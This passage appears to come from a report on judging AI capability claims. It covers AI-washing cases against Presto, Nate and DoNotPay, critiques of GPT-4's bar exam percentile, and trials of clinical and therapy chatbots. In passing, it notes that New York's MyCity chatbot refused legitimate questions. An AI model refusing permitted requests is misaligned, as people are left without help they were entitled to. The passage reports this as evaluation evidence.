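A restaurant manager can use the first rate to judge how often the system will interrupt the staff. An investor also needs to know how much labour each order takes, because that affects whether costs rise with sales. If entering an order takes one minute, a million orders would take almost 17,000 hours of work with the original version and almost 12,000 with the advanced one. Off-site workers may have cost less than restaurant staff, so the business could still have been viable, but it was not the one Presto had described.

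Presto corrected the record in stages after it learned that the SEC was investigating. In October 2023 it disclosed that people off-site entered and checked orders. In November it said that over 70% of orders needed these workers, and in December it explained that this figure came from the few restaurants with the advanced version. At most of the others, every order needed them. Presto also disclosed the 85% average in December, so even by its own definition only some restaurants had reached 95%.

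#### Internal warnings and the money raised

People inside Presto had understood the problem much earlier. In January 2022 one executive told another that accuracy wasn't a major worry, because it could reach 95% or more with humans involved. That was a fair estimate of how accurate the software and the humans could be together, but it doesn't measure the software alone. In October 2022 a senior executive warned colleagues not to talk to customers about an "automation rate", because the term implied that nobody was supervising. Three months later another objected that Presto was advertising its AI's accuracy to investors when "AI is doing NONE of the work". Several other senior executives raised similar concerns.

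By the time the merger closed in September 2022, Ventoux had raised about $55.5 million in a private placement, a sale of shares to selected investors. About $49.8 million went to Presto. Presto had already published completion rates of 95% or more, which it had received from Hi Auto and not checked. It had also claimed that the system eliminated human order taking, without knowing in detail how much human help Hi Auto's technology needed. The five registration statements came later, so they cannot have influenced the buyers in this placement. A second private placement brought in about $9.5 million in May 2023, after the last statement. The SEC did not estimate how much of this money investors would have kept if they had known about the workers.

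The order does not establish that anyone intended to deceive, although the internal messages look damning. The SEC relied on a provision that a company can violate through negligence. It also found that nobody at Presto had formal responsibility for checking that its filings were accurate. The SEC ordered Presto to stop violating the law but did not fine it, taking into account its finances and cooperation. Nasdaq had suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024.

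### The shopping app Nate

Nate was an app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any shopping website. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million from investors between 2019 and 2022. The SEC (2025) alleges in a civil complaint that he did so by fraud. When one investor asked in February 2020 how often a human had to get involved, he gave success rates of 93% to 97%. At the time, according to the complaint, contract workers were placing virtually all the orders by hand. In June 2021 an employee told him that the automation rate was "essentially zero". That autumn Nate began automating a significant share of purchases, but with bots that worked only on particular websites.

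The investor who asked the question had also tested the app by having an employee of the fund buy something, and the purchase went through. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of investors' email addresses, so that workers could complete those orders promptly. A successful purchase did not show that the app was automated, since it would have happened with or without working AI. Timing a purchase from an account that Nate did not recognise would have been a better test, because Saniger had told another fund that an order took ten seconds on average, and doing it by hand took much longer.

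Saniger also faces criminal charges of securities fraud and wire fraud. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he restricted access to the dashboard showing the automation rate and told employees the data was a trade secret. In December 2025, MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* reported that he had pleaded not guilty and been released on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain. As of June 2026, both cases were at an early stage, according to Quinn Emanuel, and the criminal court had scheduled a status conference for 5 November. The claims against him remain allegations.

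The law firm White & Case's *Evolution of AI washing enforcement* contrasts the fraud charges against Saniger with an earlier settlement over similar facts, evidently Presto's, that rested on negligence and involved no fine. One likely reason for the difference is that prosecutors accuse Saniger of hiding the figure from most of his own staff, whereas Presto's executives argued among themselves about which term to use. A verdict in Saniger's case would test the SEC's approach in a way that settlements cannot.

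### Deception and honest misjudgement

In both cases customers could get what they had ordered, but people whom investors could not see did much of the work. Unlike ELIZA's users, who had attributed human understanding to a program, these investors credited a program with work that people had done.

People who were misled about the software did not necessarily reason badly. An analyst who covered Presto's shares took "non-intervention" to mean that no human had intervened, which is what the words suggest, and learned otherwise only from the November 2023 filing. Someone who relies on a false figure misjudges the software, but the fault lies mainly with whoever supplied the figure.

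Other facts about Presto were easier to find. In December 2022 an asset manager who had studied the company complained that it should be "front and center" about having only one commercial deployment of Presto Voice. The product also brought in a very small part of revenue, and Presto had no patented technology. The manager warned that anyone who had to discover this on their own would be very unlikely to invest. Buyers who skipped this research and paid for a fast-growing AI business were misled about the workers, but they also made a mistake of their own.

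Investors can also misjudge a technology without being misled. Suppose an investor read Presto's full correction in December 2023 and bet that the share of orders needing a worker would fall from 70% to 5% within a year. If it did not, the investor would have overrated the technology despite having accurate information, and the SEC would have had no reason to step in. Enforcement records therefore contain very few such errors, although they may be common.

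These records are also a poor guide to how common AI washing is. WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions of all kinds in the year to September 2026, down from 583 two years earlier. A change in the number of AI cases could reflect the SEC's priorities as easily as companies' honesty.

This kind of deception is older than the current interest in AI. Quinn Emanuel compares Nate with Nikola, a vehicle maker whose promotional film seemed to show a prototype driving under its own power when it was rolling downhill. In March 2024, the SEC reached its first AI-washing settlements, with the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. They paid a combined $400,000 over claims that they used AI in ways they did not. The Federal Trade Commission's case against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", concerned promises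 to customers rather than investors.

### The SEC's warning of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 the SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors. He said the main concern was whether companies are accurate about "material" information, meaning facts that would matter to a reasonable investor, and that "enforcement will be present" where they fail to disclose it (Prentice 2026, *US SEC’s top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that his lawyers are also looking for people who use AI to deceive social media users.

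This was a warning. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) notes that the Reuters report named no company, filing or deal under examination. The EconoTimes article also describes two earlier steps, neither of which created a rule. In June 2024, SEC staff said they would consider whether companies described their current or planned uses of AI and had a reasonable basis for claims about its prospects. In December 2025, an advisory committee recommended that companies define what they mean by AI and report separately on its effects on their operations and on consumers.

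Presto's investors needed definitions of "automated" and "intervention", and a count of the people involved. A definition of AI would not have helped them much, because Presto's software did include AI-assisted speech recognition. An investor reading a company's claims about a language model in 2026 could likewise ask who checks the output, how often they change it, and who pays them.

Woodcock's inquiry also covers more than what the technology can do. Investors were worried about circular deals, in which, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. A company could describe its model's abilities accurately and still mislead investors about the independent demand for the model.

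### Investors who underrate models

When he announced the charges against Saniger, the acting US attorney, Matthew Podolsky, argued that such deception makes investors sceptical of real breakthroughs. His office gave no measurement of this effect, but it is plausible. Someone who lost money on Nate might have concluded that software cannot reliably fill in a checkout page. That would have been a reasonable conclusion about Nate's technology in 2021, but it would be misleading in 2026, when OpenAI lists filling in online forms among the uses of GPT-6 Astra.

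Investors have also raised their estimates of what models can do. In February 2026, shares in software companies fell after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do office work such as reviewing contracts. Many investors apparently decided that models could replace more of these companies' products than they had thought. If so, they had been underrating the models, or at least how soon the models would become competitors.

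The fall in share prices does not prove that investors' new opinion was correct. They may have underrated models in January, overreacted in February, or done some of both. A demonstration of contract review does not show how often the model misses a clause, and customers might keep paying software companies for support and security even if a model could do the central task. The companies' sales over the following years will be the test of the investors' judgement.

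#### What a price change can reveal

Researchers who want to know how shares respond to an AI claim can use an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved on the day of the announcement given what the whole market did, and subtract this from the actual change:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return.

If a share falls 9% on a day when the market's movement predicts a 2% fall, the abnormal return is −7%. If no other news about the company came out that day, the announcement is the most likely cause. The method measures how strongly investors reacted, so a false claim that many people believed would also produce a large abnormal return.

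Funding is harder to study, because private companies raise money rarely and at negotiated prices. Nate failed to complete its next funding round after The Information, a technology news outlet, cast doubt on its AI in June 2022. The article is a plausible cause, but start-ups in general found it harder to raise money that year as interest rates rose.

Even a clean measurement leaves the reason for a fall uncertain. In the simplest model of a share's value, a company earns the same profit every year and

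value = yearly profit ÷ the yearly return investors require.

A software company that earns $100 million a year is worth $1.25 billion if investors require an 8% annual return. If they come to believe there is a 22% chance that language models will take half its profit, its expected profit drops to $89 million and its value falls by 11%. If interest rates rise instead and investors require 9%, its value also falls by 11%, even though nobody has changed their mind about what models can do.

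#### The falls of autumn 2026

The second explanation fits the market falls of autumn 2026 much better. According to Prentice, shares in large technology companies fell in the last week of October as the companies disclosed how much cash they were spending on AI while interest rates were rising. Investors doubted whether the spending could continue and whether revenue would arrive soon enough to cover the cost of data centres and borrowing. Those doubts are separate from the question of whether a model can review a contract.

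A company with good models can still be a bad investment. If several companies offer models of similar quality, competition may push prices down until customers keep most of the benefit. A company may also build more data centres than it needs, or borrow at a rate its profits cannot cover.

Doubts about returns can include doubts about ability, since customers will not keep paying for a system that makes too many mistakes. To separate the two, an investor would need to know why customers leave. Cancellations over wrong answers are evidence of the model's limits. A company can lose just as much revenue when customers switch to a cheaper model that does the job equally well, but that loss doesn't show that its own model performed badly.

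## Exam scores and trials in professional roles

Companies also promote their models with exam results, which look more objective than a measure a company has invented, such as Presto's "non-intervention" rate. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. American law graduates normally have to pass the bar exam before they can practise, so readers could easily take the result as evidence that a model could do a lawyer's work. News outlets and legal scholars repeated the figure.

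### GPT-4's bar exam percentile

The Uniform Bar Exam is worth 400 points, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for essays. GPT-4's reported score was 298. The exam's administrators do not publish percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for the percentile it reported. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source and found only a footnote in which the researchers who ran the simulation mentioned a chart from a recent exam. OpenAI's percentile fits the chart for the February 2019 Illinois exam, which puts 300 points at the 90th percentile.

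Most people who sit the exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters, who on average score much lower than first-timers. GPT-4's rank therefore falls as the comparison group gets stronger:

| GPT-4's estimated percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | About 90th | 95th | 69th |
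| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

Martínez estimated the last two rows by assuming that first-timers' scores follow a bell curve with an average of 287.6. On that curve, 62% of first-timers score below GPT-4 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. The other 69% pass, and GPT-4 outscores 31 of every 69 of them (62 − 31 = 31), or 45%. The paper's abstract instead gives the 48th percentile, which corresponds to a score of 300 in the paper's table.

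The last row is the most relevant for choosing between GPT-4 and a lawyer. Any of the rows can be used to judge how fast models were improving, because the previous model, GPT-3.5, had ranked around the 2nd percentile at best. The researchers who ran the simulated exam reject Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so*.

The score itself is also uncertain. Martínez gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice questions again and it got 75.6% right, almost exactly the original 75.7%. But it got 70.9% when told only to answer the question, and 79.5% when the instructions included sample questions with explained answers. Those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles among people who passed. The essay mark is harder to trust. The graders were lawyers, but they had no official marking guide or examiner training, and they did not grade blind at first. They compared GPT-4's essays with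 successful answers from Maryland whose exact marks are unknown.

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably score far higher. A score of 370 or more would end the dispute over comparison groups, since Martínez puts 370 at or above the 99th percentile in all of them, but it would not show whether the model could do a lawyer's work.

### Construct validity

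Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, so it depends on what someone concludes from the score. The bar exam is a good test of whether GPT-4 could answer bar exam questions in 2023, but a much weaker test of whether it could advise clients, partly for reasons that Martínez lists. The exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, so it would not include the city ordinance on changing shifts. Its multiple-choice questions are also unlike lawyers' daily work. And a model has absorbed so much text in training that it is in effect taking an open-book exam, while people answer from memory.

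People who pass the bar exam have usually spent years at law school, where they learned skills the exam does not test, such as interviewing clients. A model can pass without having learned those skills, so the same score is weaker evidence that a model can do a lawyer's job than that a law graduate can.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to check a test against others. Scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together, and should agree less closely with scores on tests of other abilities. GPT-4's results in 2023 gave some reason to doubt that its scores fit this pattern. Half of the bar exam is essays, yet GPT-4 ranked between the 8th and 22nd percentiles on an advanced school exam in English literature. On three exams that involved writing, its percentile was no higher than GPT-3.5's. Legal and literary essays may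 call for different skills, but the contrast with the bar exam result was one of Martínez's reasons for examining that result more closely.

Test results often give weak support for the conclusions drawn from them. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions are contested. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

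Many benchmarks also reuse exams written for people. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score does not show that a model can do harder arithmetic. The review is limited because two experts judging the same paper agreed only moderately well, and because benchmarks published since 2024 may be better.

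### How often models guess

An exam score does not measure how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. Artificial Analysis put that rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Suppose two models can each correctly answer 80 of 100 questions about employment law, and any guess they make at the other 20 is wrong.

| Invented example | Guesses 59% of the time | Guesses 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
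| Right answers | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong answers | 12 | 2 |
| "I don't know" | 8 | 18 |
| Share of the answers given that are right | 87% | 98% |

Both models score 80%, but the first would mislead the shop owner six times as often. If the test were multiple choice with four options, the first model would score higher, about 83% against 80.5%, because a quarter of its guesses would be right by luck. A weaker model that could answer only 75 of the questions, and guessed on 10% of the rest, would mislead her two or three times.

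The 59% comes from one test of factual knowledge at one effort setting, so the rate for questions about employment law could be quite different. A product with a search tool might also find facts the model doesn't know. Refusing to answer has drawbacks too, as New York's auditors found when the MyCity chatbot declined legitimate questions. An organisation choosing a model to give advice needs to know how often it answers correctly, answers wrongly and refuses, but an exam mark shows only how often it answers correctly.

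### From written questions to real people

Researchers can test advice more directly by asking whether it would help anyone. For *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) took 200 recent requests for advice from Reddit and paid people to compare models' replies with the top-rated human reply. Google's T5, which had outscored people on a popular language benchmark, wrote advice at least as helpful as the human reply in only 14% of cases, and GPT-3 did so in 4%. The standard was high, since even the second-best human reply met it only 41% of the time.

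Those models are now outdated. The study also did not include a role trial, in which a model does or helps with the work of a role and researchers measure the results for real people. Zellers and colleagues thought it unethical to post machine-written advice to people with real problems, so nobody acted on the advice.

Medicine has the most trials of language models in professional roles, but many medical experiments use written cases. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases of joint and immune diseases, and a randomly chosen half could use a language model. Students with a model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the others. For one rare disease of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and 0%.

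This is strong evidence that a model can help a student with a written case. But someone has already examined the patient in such a case and decided which facts to include. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues that most medical benchmarks have this flaw, because they provide complete histories put together by experts. A real patient may be frightened and only half able to say what is wrong, and the doctor has to decide what to ask next and when to stop. Software that predicts court rulings from the facts in the judgment has much the same advantage.

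Professionals can also make mistakes by relying on a model. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions with a model's help. Their invitations did not mention that the model's answer or citations would be wrong on some questions. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but they also relied on it when they should not have. How often that happens in a clinic depends on how often the model is wrong there and what else the physician can check.

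### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of medical training and a year's internship. In early 2025 it introduced AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o to check the officers' work. The program runs during each visit:

1. The officer types notes, test orders, a diagnosis or a prescription into the patient's record.
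2. When the officer moves on from an important field, the software sends the record so far to the model.
3. The model returns green for no concern, yellow for advice the officer may open, or red for a possible danger.
4. The officer must read a red warning before continuing, but is free to ignore it.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without AI Consult. Penda randomly chose which officers in each clinic would get the tool. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which group a visit belonged to, then checked the records of 5,666 visits. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, which means they avoided one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14.

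Penda's work with its staff also contributed to this result. In the first month, officers who could see the red warnings left almost as many problems uncorrected as officers who could not. Penda then coached its staff, appointed a champion in each clinic and told officers how they ranked against their colleagues. A clinic that installed the same software without this effort might benefit much less.

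The physicians on the panel also saw only the records. A tool that comments on records can improve them without changing the patient's care, for example by prompting an officer to write down advice already given aloud. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the panel and took part in the analysis.

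#### A trial that measured patients' recovery

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a second trial at Penda, which tested whether patients recovered. Between April and July 2025, the researchers followed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers, about half of whom were randomly assigned to have AI Consult. Experts then judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

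Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. The groups had used the clinics in different proportions, with one clinic accounting for 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so this too could be chance. In absolute terms, the tool's effect could be anywhere from preventing 13 failures per 1,000 patients to causing one extra.

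The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Most patients at these clinics get better anyway, so there are few failures to prevent, and the researchers estimate that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes the trade-off between measuring changes in the notes, which are easy to trace to the model, and measuring survival, which matters more to patients but depends on much besides the model.

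AI Consult again improved the notes. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in the AI group's records. But the trial found no difference in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or diagnosed high blood pressure. The clearest practical gain was a small drop in antibiotic spending, about 15 cents per patient, while the model cost about 4 cents.

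The main problem was probably that officers took too little of the advice, most of which was sound. Experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of these visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered 72% of the officers' decisions unjustified.

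Professionals also sometimes follow a model's bad advice. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* cites a study in sixteen Kenyan clinics in which a model gave harmful recommendations in 7.8% of visits. Clinicians adopted these recommendations, at least in part, 59% of the time, although follow-up found no injured patients. Officials who assume that professionals will catch a model's mistakes and accept its good suggestions need evidence for both assumptions.

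### The same patients, judged in two ways

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better notes mean better care at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers saw each patient first and wrote a care plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could revise it. A physician then examined and treated the same patient without using the model's advice. Later the physician rated both versions of the plan, in random order and without being told which was which.

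Health workers using the model changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and after 95% of visits they said it had helped them give better care. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the model's advice lowered that share by less than one percentage point.

Academic doctors who had never met the patients also rated the plans for 59 of them, using the written notes. Abaluck and colleagues chose these cases because the physicians had already rated the original plan as especially harmful, or the revised plan as much better or worse than the original.

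| Same 59 patients | Academic doctors, from the notes | Physicians who had examined the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after the model's advice | −16 points | −4 points, possibly chance |
| Change in plans that risked short-term harm | −13 points | −5 points, possibly chance |

The academic doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whom health workers treated differently because of the model's advice. The academic doctors had more training and may have better understood the long-term risks, but the physicians had met the patients and may have known who would not keep up a more demanding treatment.

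Laboratory tests were a third source of evidence, and they also supported caution. After receiving the model's advice, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

The model made nearly four recommendations per patient. Its suggestions about tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's as towards it. Health workers followed about a third of all recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plan closer to the physician's. So their approval of the tool was a poor guide to its value, as user satisfaction was for GOV.UK Chat.

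The model's advice was limited partly by the information it received. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the symptoms that the physician had recorded, its advice improved, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. The Nigerian result means that ratings of written notes are not enough to establish that patients benefited. It does not prove that the improvements in Kenya were confined to the notes, because Penda's officers had more training than Kano's health workers and Penda spent months adapting its tool.

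### Patients who talk to the model themselves

Most people who ask a chatbot about a symptom do so without a clinician involved. Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, studied Americans who used Google's health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. They all talked to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but for some users the model had detailed instructions to ask about their condition, explain what to expect and suggest questions for the doctor, while for the rest it had minimal instructions.

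| Rated positively | Detailed instructions | Minimal instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: preparation was comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Patients: felt prepared for the visit | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patients: confident about what to ask | 81.4% | 67.1% |

The gap shows how much the instructions given to a model can matter. It does not show that patients do better with a chatbot than without one, because everyone had one. The trial also lost most of its participants. Of the 5,960 people randomly assigned, 802 had a conversation that counted. The survey of patients covered 460 conversations, and a follow-up survey two weeks later covered only 95.

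Clinicians' ratings did not correlate significantly with patients' ratings, so the study found no sign that patients who felt well prepared were more likely to have received preparation a clinician would consider thorough. Clinicians reviewed the conversations only afterwards. The study excluded pregnant women and people with known mental health disorders, who may need the most care. All its authors worked for Google.

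Google also let a chatbot take medical histories from 98 patients at one hospital while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, but they corrected or added to as many as six, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026). The study was small and had no comparison group. By a statistical rule of thumb, something that never happens in n cases could still have a true rate as high as 3/n. For 98 patients that is about 3%, or up to 30 dangerous conversations a day at Penda's rate of 1,000 daily visits.

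These medical studies had different comparison groups and left the decisions to different people:

| Study | Compared with | Who decided on treatment | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | Officers without the tool | Clinical officers | 8 days |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Officers without the tool | Clinical officers | 14 days |
| Abaluck and colleagues | The same plan before the model's advice | A physician who did not use the advice | 1–2 days, for laboratory tests |
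| Tan and colleagues | The same model with minimal instructions | The patient's own doctor | 14 days, for a small minority |

In every study, a person made the medical decisions and could be held responsible for them. The studies tested models as assistants to doctors or patients, not as replacements for doctors.

### Therapy chatbots

ELIZA imitated a therapist in 1966, but nobody tested whether it helped patients. Almost sixty years later, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a language-model chatbot trained on examples of good therapeutic practice, in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*. They used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety disorder or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned the participants to Therabot or a waiting list.

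Therabot's users had on average 51% fewer symptoms of depression, 31% fewer of anxiety and 19% fewer concerns related to eating disorders, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These figures show how users changed over time, so they do not by themselves measure the chatbot's effect. People often seek help when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. If people on a waiting list improved by 20%, for example, a 51% improvement among users would be only 31 percentage points greater. Therabot's users did improve more than people on the waiting list, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

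People on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing, so some of the difference could come from the attention and hope that any new treatment brings. A waiting list is still the right comparison for the many patients who would otherwise get no treatment, because they need to know whether a chatbot is better than nothing. Nicholas Jacobson, who led the project, points out in Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) that the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. The trial did not compare the chatbot with a therapist, which is the comparison that someone with a place at a good clinic needs.

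Other designs can separate the possible causes. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. If the two chatbots in such a trial did equally well and beat the assessments, the therapy chatbot's special design would not have added much. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* describes Woebot Health's trial of two versions of its self-help program Woebot, one with generative AI and one that followed fixed rules. Because both groups had a chatbot, the trial could be double-blind, which is impossible with a waiting list. It lasted two weeks with no follow-up, so it could not show whether any benefit persisted.

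Dartmouth's researchers also warn that without a clinician's oversight, such chatbots can become dangerous to someone in a mental health crisis. A trial of 210 people is too small to rule this out. If a chatbot gave a dangerous reply to one user in 200, there would probably be no such reply in a trial with 100 users, and a single one would hardly change the average symptom score. Therabot's result also doesn't extend to the general chatbots that many people confide in, which have different training and instructions.

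A chatbot can also sound more caring than a clinician without being more competent. *MentalHospital* (2026) tested 12 language models, 8 psychiatric experts and 14 trainees in simulated encounters with patients. The best models scored 2.16 for expressed empathy, compared with 1.22 for the experts. But the strongest medical model trailed the trainees by an average of 27 percentage points and the experts by 37 on objective measures of clinical competence. The experts interviewed patients more efficiently, which may have left less room for sympathetic remarks.

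In the simulation, the best models outscored the experts on rigorous diagnosis and appropriate treatment as well as on sounding kind. But someone who chose a therapist by the warmth of the first few replies would probably choose the model, and would learn little about whether it had missed something serious.

### How trial results age

A trial tests one version of a system at one time. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, and more capable models were not yet available. The journal accepted Agweyu and colleagues' paper in June 2026, nearly a year after the last patient joined, and by then developers had released much stronger models. Agweyu and colleagues ask readers to treat the result as a benchmark of its time. Citing it in late 2026 as proof that language models do not help patients would be underclaiming, since the trial could not rule out a modest benefit even from GPT-4o.

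Experts considered 4% of the red warnings unsafe or inappropriate. That figure depended heavily on GPT-4o and its instructions, and a newer model would probably do better. But the officers' reluctance to take sound advice depended on their habits and workload, so it would limit a better model too. Missing information would limit it as well, because no model can take account of a symptom that nobody has recorded, although a better one might ask about it.

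Improving a model can also change how people use it. If its warnings are nearly always right, clinicians may stop checking them and follow the rare wrong one. The net effect could still be good, but researchers cannot calculate it by putting a new model's lower error rate into an old trial's results.

AI Consult is designed to work with any general language model, so the model is easy to replace, and a clinic could be using a different one from the trial under the same product name. Running a new trial for every release would take too long. But AI Consult already has a "shadow mode", in which the model reads real records and produces warnings that nobody in the clinic sees. Penda used it to see which warnings officers without the tool would have received. The same method could compare an old model with its replacement on the same visits, and doctors could review the cases where their warnings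 differed.

A city office could do something similar for the shop owner. It could run a role trial that randomly assigns callers to a chatbot or a human adviser, then check some months later how many had given their staff the legal notice. Before replacing the model, it could put the trial's questions to the new model and have a lawyer read the answers that differed from the old model's. If the new model answered better but also guessed more often, the office would need to see how callers dealt with the guesses before relying on the trial's result.

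## What proof regulators ask for

DoNotPay sold what it called "the world's first robot lawyer" for $36 every two months. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, closed a case against the company with an order that sets out the evidence DoNotPay must have before it compares its software to a lawyer again.

### The robot lawyer

The FTC's *Complaint* describes DoNotPay advertisements that promised "ironclad" demand letters and the power to sue anyone by pressing a button. The company's website also carried a quotation, credited to the Los Angeles Times, that called the robot's work astonishingly similar to that of human lawyers. The quotation came from a high-school student's opinion piece on a site where young people post their own articles.

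A subscriber who wanted to sue over an assault typed a short phrase about the incident. The chatbot answered any added questions or concerns with the same irrelevant reply about updating personal details. It then produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that failing to settle could be costly. A lawyer would have asked much more before writing anything.

The FTC alleged that DoNotPay never tested whether its legal features performed as a lawyer would, that its employees had not checked the quality of most of the documents and advice, and that it had not hired any lawyers to do so. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the charges, so no court ruled on them. A spokesperson said the charges concerned a few hundred customers out of millions, and services that the company had dropped long before, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer'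 website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

### The terms of the order

DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, it may not claim that a product operates like a human lawyer, or performs any professional service like a professional in that field, unless the claim is not misleading and the evidence meets these conditions:

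1. The company has the evidence when it makes the claim, and relies on it.
2. The evidence is "sufficient in quality and quantity based on standards generally accepted in the relevant fields".
3. It is still sufficient when considered with all the other relevant and reliable evidence.
4. It draws on the expertise of professionals in the area, and qualified people have gathered and evaluated it objectively.
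5. The profession generally accepts that evidence of this kind gives accurate and reliable results.

In the order, "professional services" include medicine, psychology, accounting, translation and teaching, so it would still apply if the company sold a robot accountant instead. DoNotPay must also keep any tests and complaints that contradict a claim until five years after it last makes that claim. The order runs for at least 20 years.

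The FTC set no pass mark, number of cases or maximum error rate. That makes the fifth condition hard to apply to law, which has an accepted exam for admitting lawyers but no obvious equivalent for judging a machine's advice. A bar exam score would be weak evidence, for the same reasons GPT-4's was. A more convincing test would be to put real clients' questions to both the software and practising lawyers, then have other lawyers grade the answers without knowing which came from the software.

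The order restricts what DoNotPay may claim but still allows it to sell untested software. Two advocacy groups had asked for more, including audits before and after release and warnings about inaccurate advice. The FTC (2025) declined, replying that requiring evidence for claims was enough. Other rules may still stop such a service. In June 2023 the State Bar of California sent DoNotPay a cease-and-desist notice alleging that it was practising law without authorisation.

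### A ban in Illinois and a limit on titles in California

Illinois went much further for therapy. The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in force since 4 August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide or advertise therapy. They may use AI for tasks such as billing and keeping notes, as long as they take full responsibility for it. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make independent decisions about treatment, or draw up treatment plans without their review and approval. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

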